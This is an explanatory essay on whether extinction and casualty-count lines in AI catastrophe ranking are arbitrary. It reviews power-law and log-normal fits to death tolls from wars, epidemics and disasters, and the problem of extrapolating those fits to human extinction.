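# The severity of AI catastrophes as a continuum, and whether extinction and casualty lines are arbitrary

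## What does it mean to draw a line through the severity of catastrophes?

Researchers, companies and governments that rank the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much more a large disaster matters than a small one. Many of them draw a line, usually at human extinction or a fixed number of deaths, and put disasters beyond it in a separate category that gets priority for money and attention. Critics object that any such line is arbitrary, because death tolls in wars and pandemics range from small to enormous with no obvious gap, and harm from AI may well vary in the same way. They would rather give each disaster a weight that rises smoothly with its size.

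Terrorists could use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills 99 percent of the world's people, or one that kills everyone. Faulty AI software in a hospital network could kill 49 patients, or 51. Anyone who treats extinction as a special category separates the two pandemics, and a statutory or voluntary rule that counts an event as catastrophic above 50 deaths separates the two software faults. Why should a line fall between either pair?

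Death counts don't settle which step is larger, because proportional and absolute comparisons lead to opposite answers. A pandemic that kills 100 percent of people kills about 1 percent more than one that kills 99 percent, while 51 deaths are about 4 percent more than 49. In absolute numbers the step between the pandemics is larger, since 1 percent of roughly eight billion people is 80 million. The pandemic pair adapts a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Nick Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone would cut off the rest of human history, a reason that doesn't depend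 on how often such wars happen.

### Two kinds of line

The *extinction line* is the practice of treating human extinction as a separate category when setting priorities. A *casualty threshold* is a fixed number or share of deaths above which an event counts as catastrophic.

Both are used for AI, though rarely in such a clean form. OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe when it kills or injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, found this too vague to serve as a risk tolerance because the company attaches no probability to any specific risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put the boundary of "catastrophic" at about 10 percent of the world population, but they count everyone affected, not only the dead. They put harm from which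 humanity could never recover its full potential in a separate, higher class.

That top class, usually called *existential catastrophe*, includes both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The standard wording comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of such a loss of potential, including a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilization. She adds that only premature extinction counts, because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever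 anyone does. Philosophers dispute how sharp this category's boundary is.

Bostrom uses the existential line to set priorities. His rule, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impartial altruists and concedes that there are other moral ends. Even so, the rule puts a pandemic that kills four billion people in the same category as no catastrophe at all, as long as humanity can recover.

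Here, *severity* means the size of a catastrophe, measured in deaths unless another measure is named. Bostrom instead uses the word for how badly an event affects each person, and calls the number of people affected its scope. Counting deaths allows comparison with wars and pandemics, but it can mislead about long-run effects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a large and healthy population could permanently lose all influence over its own future without anyone dying, while a catastrophe that killed billions might leave survivors able to recover. Someone who cares mainly about the long run would consider the first case worse, although the second has the higher death count. The paper adopts a strict biological definition of extinction, under which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that spares even a few people does not count.

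### Heavy tails and power laws

The *exceedance probability* of a given size is the chance that an event is at least that large. Plotting it against size shows how quickly large events become rare, which varies greatly from one quantity to another.

Some quantities, such as city populations and wealth, have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are rare but far more likely than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The average is of little use for describing such quantities. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of American cities, towns and villages, which had an average of 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, although a large share of the population lives in cities hundreds or thousands of times bigger. The average height of American men, about 180 cm, is useful because even the most extreme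 individuals differ from it by only a factor of about two. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) draws the same contrast between weight and wealth, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

A *power law* is a heavy tail with a particularly simple shape. The exceedance probability falls in proportion to severity raised to the power minus α:

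P(N ≥ n) = (n/n₀)^(−α)

Here N is an event's death toll, n is a given toll, and n₀ is the smallest toll at which the law holds. The formula gives the chance that an event with at least n₀ deaths has at least n. The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If n₀ is 1,000 deaths, the share of these events that reach each size is as follows.

| Deaths, at least | α = 0.67 | α = 2 |
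|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | all |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 102 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 479 | 1 in 100 million |

A tenfold rise in deaths makes an event about 4.7 times rarer at α = 0.67 and 100 times rarer at α = 2. In the bottom row, the two columns differ by a factor of about 200,000, so a modest error in α matters a great deal when estimating the risk of very large disasters.

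Published exponents are easy to misread because authors define α on different curves. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) defines it on the exceedance probability, as the formula above does. Clauset and his co-authors define it on the density, which gives the relative frequency of each exact size, and the density exponent is always larger by 1. So when Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports 1.80 for the intensity of wars, the tail exponent is 0.80. (Newman measures intensity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war, not as a raw death toll.) Statisticians who work on extreme values often report ξ, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent.

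Newman shows that a power law has no finite mean when α is 1 or less. The mean of any actual sample is finite, but it keeps jumping as larger events come in and never settles. Deaths cannot behave this way without limit, because no event can kill more people than are alive. The world population is therefore the *upper bound* of the distribution, and the power law must fail at or before it. The power law usually fails for small values too. Clauset and his co-authors stress that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that the most anyone can establish is that the data are consistent with one.

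Between those two ends, a power law looks the same at every size. At α = 0.67, going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 cuts the probability by the same factor as going from one million to ten million. Newman proves that no other kind of distribution has this property. A bell curve is just as smooth, but it has a typical value, so one could roughly defend a line drawn "far from typical". A power law has no typical value to measure from. At the same α, the chance of at least 51 deaths is 2.6 percent lower than the chance of at least 49. If the same law held all the way up to the world population, which is a large assumption, the chance of killing everyone would be only 0.7 percent lower than the chance of killing at least 99 percent.

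### Three claims in one argument

The case against lines conflates three claims that need separate support. The *probability claim* is that the probability of exceeding a given severity falls without a break as severity rises. The *badness claim* is that catastrophes get worse without a break as severity rises, so a few more deaths never make an event suddenly much worse. The *arbitrariness claim* is the conclusion that any line through the range is arbitrary. Only the probability claim has data behind it, which makes it tempting to infer the arbitrariness claim from it directly.

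A line drawn through a smooth distribution can still mark a real change. Suppose daily temperatures in a town follow a smooth curve centered on 5 °C. A reading between −1 and 0 is nearly as likely as one between 0 and 1, and nothing in the curve distinguishes 0 °C. Yet the town pond freezes there because of the physics of water, which no analysis of the temperature readings would reveal. Similarly, a smooth distribution of death tolls leaves open whether something changes when the last person dies.

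A gap in the probabilities of outcomes also does not imply a jump in their value. A lottery that pays either $1 or $1 million never pays an amount in between, but the value of money does not jump anywhere between those amounts.

Let B(n) be the badness of an event with n deaths. The expected badness of a risk is the sum, over every possible n, of P(N = n) × B(n). The probability claim is about P, while the badness claim is about B, and no fact about the shape of P determines the shape of B. Someone who holds that a catastrophe's badness is simply the number of people it kills has accepted the badness claim before looking at any statistics. Someone who follows Parfit and counts the generations who would never be born has reason to expect B to jump at the upper bound, where everyone dies, and no record of past wars could refute that.

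Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes an AI counterpart to the pond. In this toy model, a control parameter varies randomly along a smooth distribution. The parameter might stand for the computing power used to train a system or for how independently the system acts. Below a critical value, the system sits in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state vanishes and the system shifts to a different one, so a tiny change in the parameter can turn zero loss into a very large one. The model shows that smooth inputs can produce abrupt outcomes. It isn't evidence that real AI systems behave this way, because Perrier assumes the jump and leaves open what the parameter would measure.

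The probability claim still matters. If death tolls had a gap, say with no event ever killing between 40 and 4,000 people, a casualty threshold could sit anywhere inside it without changing how any event is classified. Without a gap, events will fall just on either side of any threshold, and the rule will treat them very differently despite their similar death tolls. A smooth distribution therefore makes a badly justified line more harmful, but it cannot show that a line lacks justification.

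Taleb's book describes a related problem. Multiplying the chance of crossing a threshold K by the harm at K gives the expected harm from events above K only if all those events are equally bad. If harm is measured in deaths, with K at 50 and α at 2, events above the threshold kill 100 people on average, so this calculation misses half the harm. At α = 0.67, the average is finite only because of the upper bound, and the calculation misses almost all the harm. An agency that tracks only the chance of exceeding 50 deaths therefore does not distinguish an event that kills 51 people from one that kills 51 million.

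### What "arbitrary" can mean

If both the probability claim and the badness claim are true, whether lines are arbitrary still depends on what "arbitrary" means. The literature on catastrophe uses the word, or ideas close to it, in at least three ways.

Sometimes people call a line arbitrary because it marks no natural break, meaning that cases just above it differ from cases just below it no more than any two neighboring cases do. The 50-death rule is plainly arbitrary in this sense, and so is a line at 10 percent of the world population, at least if only deaths matter.

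One can also accept that there are real differences between catastrophes but object that the line is in the wrong place. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's classification ranks genocide below existential risks by definition, because genocide strikes one kind of human life and not the whole species. This objection does not depend on death tolls being continuous. A critic could think that genocide differs in kind from other mass killing and reject Bostrom's classification because it leaves out that difference.

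In the weakest sense, drawing a line means adopting a convention that could have been different. A speed limit of 50 could have been 55, and drivers going just over the limit are about as dangerous as those going just under it, but a road with a posted limit is safer than one where the police judge each case separately. Such a line has to be justified by its usefulness. It lets people coordinate, is easy to check, and is hard to argue away after the fact. The fact that the number could have been different is a reason to ask whether another would work better, but not an objection to having one.

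Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. The number depends on the scale we choose, but the water freezes at the same temperature either way. A casualty threshold is purely a convention unless someone can point to a change in the world at that number. Extinction is not a convention in this sense, because humanity would not be extinct if 2 percent of people survived, wherever we drew the line. Anyone who calls the extinction line arbitrary therefore has to make a stronger claim, either that nothing of moral importance changes with the last death, or that the important change comes earlier, perhaps when too few survivors remain for humanity to recover.

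## Do death tolls from wars and pandemics form one continuous distribution?

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist and Quaker pacifist, tried to put what he called deadly quarrels, from a single murder to a world war, on one scale. According to American Scientist's article *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, his catalogue runs from about 1820 to 1950. He gave each quarrel a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of its deaths, so a quarrel of magnitude 3 killed 1,000 people and one of magnitude 6 killed a million. The archived version of his data, *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809–1949* (2016), lists 779 pairs of opponents with magnitudes from 2.5 to 7.5, or about 300 to 30 million deaths.

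Larger quarrels were rarer, but their frequency fell more slowly with size above about 1,000 deaths. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) summarizes Richardson's result as two power laws, one for events from murders up to about 1,000 deaths and one for larger events, with powers of about 2.4 and 1.5. If these are density exponents, the tail exponents (α) are about 1.4 and 0.5. A quarrel ten times as large was then roughly 25 times as rare below 1,000 deaths, but only about three times as rare above that.

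No single power law fits both stretches, which counts against the idea that one law describes killing at every size. But the probability claim requires only a curve without a break, and a change of slope isn't a break. The exceedance probability keeps falling through the bend at 1,000 deaths, though more slowly afterwards. The bend is a statistical reason to put a casualty threshold there, but a weak one, because all that changes is how quickly quarrels become rarer with size.

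Part of the bend may come from what researchers count as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for the separate events inside a single war. These correspond to α values of 0.5 to 0.7 and 1.5, close to Richardson's slopes for large and small quarrels. Researchers who count each clash separately will find a much thinner tail than those who combine the same clashes into wars.

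### How researchers fit a tail

Richardson's statistics were not rigorous by modern standards. Researchers who have returned to his question fit the tail in three steps, and the choices they make in those steps explain much of their disagreement.

Researchers begin by choosing a threshold, u, and ignoring every event below it. A low threshold can distort the fit, because historians often miss small events and because small events may follow a different law, as murders did in Richardson's data. A high threshold can leave too few events for a reliable estimate. There is no agreed way to choose the threshold. Some researchers read it off a plot, while others use an algorithm that tries many values and keeps the lowest one that gives an acceptable fit.

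Next they estimate α from the n events that remain. For a pure power law, the standard estimate is the value of α under which the observed data would have been most probable:

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the death tolls. If u is 10,000 and the three wars above it killed 20,000, 100,000 and 1 million people, the natural logarithms of the tolls divided by u are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61. These add up to 7.60, so α is 3/7.60, or 0.39. The standard error is roughly α/√n, or 0.23 here, so three wars are far too few to estimate α precisely.

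Many researchers instead fit a more general curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. They apply it to the excesses, meaning the amounts by which events overshoot the threshold:

P(W ≥ w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

W is the excess, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The curve is justified by a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this curve, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. Researchers can check the fit by raising the threshold further, which should leave ξ unchanged apart from noise.

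Researchers then test the fit, often by drawing many artificial samples from the fitted law. The p-value is the share of those samples that deviate from the law at least as much as the real data do. A p-value near zero means the law describes the data poorly, but a high one means only that the law could have produced the data, so a fair test also compares the law with a rival distribution.

### Wars

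Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applied this method to 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts only battle deaths and excludes wars with fewer than 1,000 such deaths. The method set the threshold at 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars. Their density exponent was 1.53, with an error of 0.07, so α is 0.53. This is almost exactly Richardson's slope for large quarrels, although Clauset had nearly 60 more years of wars to work with. The p-value was 0.78, so the death tolls are quite consistent with a power law. But the test doesn't compare the power law with other curves, and with only 51 wars, another curve would probably fit about as well.

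Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a much broader dataset. Their 565 conflicts run from the year 1 to 2015 and include civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They count both civilian and military deaths. They left out anything with 3,000 deaths or fewer, partly because small conflicts in distant centuries probably went unrecorded. They used plots to choose a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which 331 conflicts exceeded. The generalized Pareto fit gave ξ = 1.4985, with a standard error of 0.12, so α is about 0.67. The fitted distribution implies that about 15 percent of conflicts above 25,000 deaths kill at least a million people, and about 3 percent kill at least 10 million. After they adjusted the tolls for the size of the world population, the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.37.

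Both exponents are below 1, and a power law with an exponent that low has no finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb get a finite mean by building the upper bound into the distribution. This step matters mainly when someone extends the curve to death tolls that no war has reached.

The two estimates, 0.53 and 0.67, overlap within two standard errors, but taken at face value they differ by a factor of more than three in how much rarer a war becomes when its toll rises from 1,000 deaths to 10 million. The studies also count different deaths. The Second World War has 16.6 million deaths in Clauset's data, all of them in battle, and 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's.

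### Epidemics

Data on epidemics are much sparser. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 outbreaks with at least 1,000 estimated deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death raises the mean because its estimated 137.5 million deaths make up almost two fifths of the total.

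The best threshold was around 200,000 deaths, which left 25 outbreaks and gave an estimate for ξ of 1.62, so α is about 0.62. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, so within two standard errors α could lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede that with more data from the tail the average might be finite, but they maintain that epidemics would remain extremely erratic. To check whether bad data had produced the result, they made 10,000 copies of the list in which every toll could vary by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 from which they removed between one and seven outbreaks at random. ξ stayed above 1 in almost all of these copies.

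Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 outbreaks. He agrees that a power law is compatible with them but finds no evidence that favors it over other heavy-tailed distributions. The main alternative he considers is the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law, so a power law fitted to log-normal data gives a higher α as the threshold rises.

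Corral's log-normal fits all 72 outbreaks, with a p-value of 0.94. His power law fits only the 43 outbreaks with more than about 33,000 deaths. Its p-value is 0.21, mostly because Corral takes the lowest threshold at which p exceeds 0.20. His α for these outbreaks is 0.34, much smaller than Cirillo and Taleb's. His fitted values predict the following numbers of outbreaks, which can be compared with the numbers in the list.

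| Deaths, at least | Outbreaks in the list | Log-normal | Power law (α = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35 | 33 | 29 |
| 1 million | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 million | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are not enough to choose between the two curves. The curves differ most, proportionally, in the bottom row, where the comparison depends on the Black Death alone.

Corral's better evidence is that α rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds he tried. Under a true power law, it should level off. Log-normal samples of the same size that he simulated showed the same upward drift. He also tested the two curves directly against each other. For the 21 largest outbreaks, the log-normal's extra parameter brought no significant improvement, so the simpler power law suffices. When he included smaller outbreaks,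 the test rejected the power law in favor of the log-normal. The result for the top 21 is weak evidence for a power law, because his simulated log-normal samples also had a top stretch that passed as a power law, about 23 events long on average.

Corral also objects to some of the plots. Cirillo and Taleb plot the mean excess, the average amount by which events above a threshold exceed it, and treat its rise as a sign of a power law. But by their own estimate α is below 1, which means there is no finite mean excess to plot. Another plot relies on a method that can return only positive values of ξ, so a positive result is no evidence of a power law. This last objection doesn't apply to the figure of 1.62, which comes from the generalized Pareto fit. That fit allows zero and negative values of ξ, and 1.62 is about three standard errors above zero. The objection based on simulations is harder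 to answer, because a log-normal as spread out as Corral's also resembles a power law at any threshold that leaves enough outbreaks to analyze.

Corral thinks the log-normal describes the list better than a simple power law does, but that several other distributions might do equally well and that statistics alone can't identify the true one. His log-normal still gives an epidemic that has already killed a million people an expected final toll of 109 million, compared with an average of 21 million for the 18 outbreaks in the list that killed at least a million.

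Corral also considers why epidemics might follow a power law. In a simple model of contagion, each infected person infects R₀ others on average. If R₀ is below 1, the outbreak stays small. If it is above 1, the outbreak either dies out early by luck or grows without limit. Death tolls follow a power law, with α = 0.5, only when R₀ is exactly 1. Real epidemics could end up near that point because people take precautions as an outbreak grows, which pushes the rate of transmission back down toward 1. Corral considers this argument reasonable but doesn't think it strengthens the historical evidence. In the model, the possible death tolls of a single contagious disease that meets no response fall into two separate clusters, a handful or a vast number. A smooth record of many epidemics can therefore come from mixing diseases and responses, even if each disease on its own would produce roughly two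 clusters.

### Are there any gaps?

The power law and the log-normal are both continuous distributions, so a real gap in death tolls would be evidence against both. The epidemic list has no substantial gap. When its 72 tolls are ranked by size, from 1,000 deaths to 137.5 million, the largest ratio between neighboring tolls is 2.9, between the Mexican epidemic of 1576 (2.25 million dead) and the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520 (6.5 million).

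Wars look similar. Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average wait between conflicts of at least a given size: 24 years for 500,000 deaths, 34 for 1 million, 56 for 2 million, 93 for 5 million, 133 for 10 million, 247 for 20 million and 346 for 50 million. The wait grows at every step, with no sudden jump.

Even if death tolls follow one smooth power law, a large gap can appear by chance between the largest event and the second largest. In a sample from a power law, the probability that the largest event is at least r times as large as the second largest is r^(−α). At α = 0.67, the largest event is at least twice as large 63 percent of the time and at least ten times as large 21 percent of the time. A critic who cites such a gap as a natural boundary may therefore be citing a result of chance.

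Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* that the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, nearly six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail than wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, cite an earlier estimate for attacks between 1968 and 2005 that amounts to an α of 1.4 to 1.5. With an exponent in that range, the largest event would be at least six times as large as the second largest in about 7 or 8 percent of samples. September 11 is unusual for such a distribution, but one event like this isn't enough to show that it came from a different one.

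### Other kinds of disaster

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt catalogues wars and epidemics together with famines, forced labor and natural disasters. He counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world population within a decade, or about two per century. He estimates that events killing at least 10 percent are one tenth as frequent.

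The annual rate of events that kill at least a share r of the world population is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r, which corresponds to α = 1. The rule covers only losses above 1 percent, and its upper end rests on very little data, since a rate of one event per 500 years predicts about one event in the whole period. Below 1 percent the curve flattens. If the rule held there, events that kill at least 0.1 percent would occur about 0.2 times a year, but Steinhardt finds 0.08. He suggests that the true curve may be log-normal or that historians may have missed many of the smaller events.

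The flattening is in the same direction as Corral's drifting α, with a gentle slope among smaller events and a steeper one among larger events. Richardson's bend goes the other way, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because his bend is at 1,000 deaths and 1 percent of today's world population is about 80 million people. Together, the two findings make a single exponent from murder to the Black Death hard to believe.

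Death tolls from natural disasters are heavy-tailed too. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted power laws to deaths in a large international disaster database covering 1900 to 2013. The table gives their results as α, alongside the estimates for wars and epidemics.

| Record | Deaths above | α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, battle deaths | 7,061 | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Armed conflicts, all deaths | 25,000 | 0.67 | Cirillo and Taleb |
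| Epidemics | 200,000 | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics | 33,000 | 0.34 | Corral |
| Earthquakes | 1,000 | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Storms | 100 | 0.65 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Wildfires | 50 | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 100 | 0.81 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| All disasters together | 5,000 | 0.48 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |

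The disaster figures deserve less trust than the others, because Chatterjee and Chakrabarti report no test of whether a power law fits. At least one of their error estimates also looks far too small. They give the wildfire exponent an error of 0.01, but the wildfires in the database killed 3,665 people in total, so at most 73 of them can have killed more than 50. With so few fires, the standard error would be at least 0.06. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti also found that deaths in terrorist attacks between 1910 and 2016 didn't share the power-law tail of their other records.

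Chatterjee and Chakrabarti think that the similar exponents may point to similar mechanisms. That seems doubtful. Earthquakes, typhoons and civil wars have little in common as causes of death, and the exponent depends heavily on the measure used, even for one kind of disaster. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti quote an α of about 1 for earthquakes measured by energy released, but their own estimate is 0.51 for earthquakes measured by deaths. Where people live and how well they build presumably accounts for some of the difference.

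Cirillo and Taleb, who fit curves to war deaths, say they don't assume a single process behind all conflicts either. Steinhardt found that many of the worst events had several causes, such as a famine that weakened a population before an epidemic, or a war that led to a famine. His catalogue lists the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China twice, as a war and as a famine.

### Poor records and changing times

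Estimates of the death toll from the Taiping Rebellion show how poor the records are. Fagan and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 10 million to 70 million deaths, with 20 million the most common. The Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and an unknown number for the first. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, the estimates in Cirillo and Taleb's sources range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Their list of epidemics includes only 133,500 deaths from COVID-19 because they compiled it in April 2020. The toll was about a million by the time Corral first submitted his reanalysis.

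Missing events are a worse problem than wrong numbers. Of Cirillo and Taleb's 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500, and it is very unlikely that the first fifteen centuries were peaceful enough to explain this. Their epidemic list contains one outbreak between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Corral easily found ten epidemics in Spain alone that the list leaves out, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb check their results by removing events at random, but this can't correct for the omissions because small and early events are more likely to be missing. The omissions make the shape of the curve less certain at its lower end and can create a bend there that has nothing to do with wars or diseases. Missing records are less likely to create or hide a gap in the middle of the range, because historians would have to overlook only events of a particular size.

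Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust tolls for population growth. The Antonine Plague killed perhaps 7.5 million people in the second century, equivalent to about 283 million today. The adjustment changes the exponents very little. For conflicts, α goes from 0.67 to 0.63, and for epidemics, Corral's α goes from 0.34 to 0.35. But it greatly affects apparent trends, because it inflates old disasters and makes recent centuries look milder. Clauset rejects it for wars, arguing that it assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Corral asks why anyone should divide the deaths in the plague of Athens by the population of the world instead of the population of Greece.

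Researchers disagree about whether the "long peace" since 1945 reflects a real decline in large wars, as the psychologist Steven Pinker and others believe. Clauset counts 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated histories with a constant risk of war, 62 percent contained a quiet period at least as long and as peaceful. He calculates that the peace would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. Cirillo and Taleb likewise found no trend in the number of conflicts since 1500.

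Others have found changes. Fagan and colleagues cite Spagat and van Weezel, who rejected the hypothesis of no change after 1945 or 1950 for at least some definitions of a large war, and Hjort, who identified 1965 as the most likely turning point. Using a method designed for heavy-tailed data, Fagan and colleagues detected shifts in the nineteenth century, around the two world wars and toward the end of the Cold War. If they are right, a curve fitted to two centuries of wars mixes several periods, and its exponent may not be accurate for any of them, including the present one.

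## Can a tail fitted to past disasters be extended to the death of everyone?

The deadliest event in these records, the Black Death, killed about 137.5 million people, and the world now has about eight billion. To estimate the chance of extinction from such records, researchers have to extend a fitted curve to almost 60 times the largest observed toll. The gap is smaller as a share of the population, since the Black Death killed perhaps a third of the people then alive, but no known disaster has come close to killing everyone. The evidence for one continuous distribution therefore stops well short of extinction. Estimates of the yearly chance that a war kills everyone differ by a factor of more than ten million.

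### Why an unbounded curve fails

At α = 0.67, wars in each tenfold band of death tolls are ten times as large as those in the band below but only 4.7 times rarer, so each band adds about 2.1 times as much to the average as the one below. If the bands go on forever, the average is infinite. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a phenomenon with an infinite average as "tremendously erratic and unforeseeable".

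An unbounded curve also gives some probability to impossible wars. Cirillo and Taleb fitted one version of their curve to conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, after scaling every toll up in proportion to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. Without an upper bound, their published parameters imply that about 1 in 550 of these conflicts would kill more than the entire population.

They argue that if the mean death toll were infinite, humanity would eventually be annihilated. But if wars keep breaking out at a steady rate, any curve without an upper bound implies that a war will eventually kill more people than the world contains, even if the mean is finite.

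### How Cirillo and Taleb bring in the upper bound

Extreme value theory puts bounded and unbounded quantities in separate classes. War deaths belong to the bounded class, but as long as every observed toll lies far below the bound, the data look like a sample from an unbounded power law. Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale of deaths so that the upper bound moves to infinity, fit the curve there, and then convert the results back into real deaths. The stretching function is:

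φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Y is the death toll, L is the lowest toll considered (145,000), H is the upper bound (7.2 billion) and log is the natural logarithm. When Y = L, φ(Y) = L. As Y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm shrinks toward zero and φ(Y) grows without limit.

The function barely changes tolls far below the bound but greatly increases those near it. Scaled to the 2015 population, the Second World War's 73 million deaths become 228 million, which the function raises to 231 million. The toll of the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, which killed the largest share of humanity of any conflict in the data, rises from 1.35 billion to 1.50 billion. The toll of a war that killed 99 percent of people would rise from 7.1 billion to 33 billion.

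The generalized Pareto fit gives ξ = 1.5915 and σ = 496,668 on the stretched scale. On the unstretched scale ξ is 1.5868, and the difference is tiny compared with the standard error of 0.13. Within the range of the data, then, the stretching makes practically no difference. It matters only in the conversion back to real deaths, where the chance that a conflict above the threshold kills at least y people is:

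P(Y ≥ y) = (1 + ξ(φ(y) − L)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For a war that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, y is 720 million and φ(y) − L is about 758 million. Multiplying that difference by ξ, dividing by σ and adding 1 gives 2,431, and raising this to the power −0.628 gives a probability of 0.0075, or about 1 in 134. For a war that kills at least 99 percent, φ(y) − L is about 33.2 billion and the probability is 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,440.

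The same formula gives a zero chance that a conflict kills everyone, because φ is infinite at that death toll. Yet it gives a chance of about 1 in 3,900 that a conflict leaves at most one survivor. Both numbers come from the logarithm in φ, not from anything known about war.

### The shadow mean

Since the converted distribution ends at H, it has a finite mean, which Cirillo and Taleb call the *shadow mean*. The recorded conflicts above the threshold have an average toll of 17.7 million on the rescaled figures. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the shadow mean at 36.9 million, which is 2.08 times as high. The shadow mean is higher because a sample from a heavy tail usually misses the rare events that dominate the average. The ratio of the shadow mean to the recorded average ranges from 2.88 at a threshold of 50,000 deaths to 1.85 at one million. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow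 mean only to 40.4 million.

Their published formula and parameters give a lower shadow mean, about 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the sample average. The source of the difference isn't clear, but both figures are well above the sample average.

With the published parameters, about 63 percent of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that kill more than 19 percent of humanity, the share killed in the Three Kingdoms wars. The correction shows convincingly that the average of past wars is a poor guide to the expected toll, but the size of the correction depends mostly on wars larger than any in the record.

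### The shape near the upper bound is an assumption

Other ways of ending the curve fit the data just as well. One is to count every toll larger than the world's population as an extinction, so that a war the unbounded curve puts at 20 billion deaths would kill everyone. Another is to discard those impossible tolls and scale up the probabilities of the rest. With Cirillo and Taleb's parameters, the three treatments give the following chances for a conflict above the threshold.

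| Share of humanity killed, at least | Impossible tolls become extinctions | Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | Impossible tolls discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.77% | 0.75% | 0.59% |
| 50% | 0.28% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| 100% | 0.18% | 0 | 0 |

The columns hardly differ at 1 percent, where there are data, but at 99 percent they differ by a factor of about 160. The probability claim also depends on the column. In the first, extinction is far more likely than a war that kills 99 percent and leaves a few survivors, so the curve has a jump at its last point, while in the other two it falls to zero without one. No statistical test on wars that killed at most 19 percent of humanity can distinguish between these columns.

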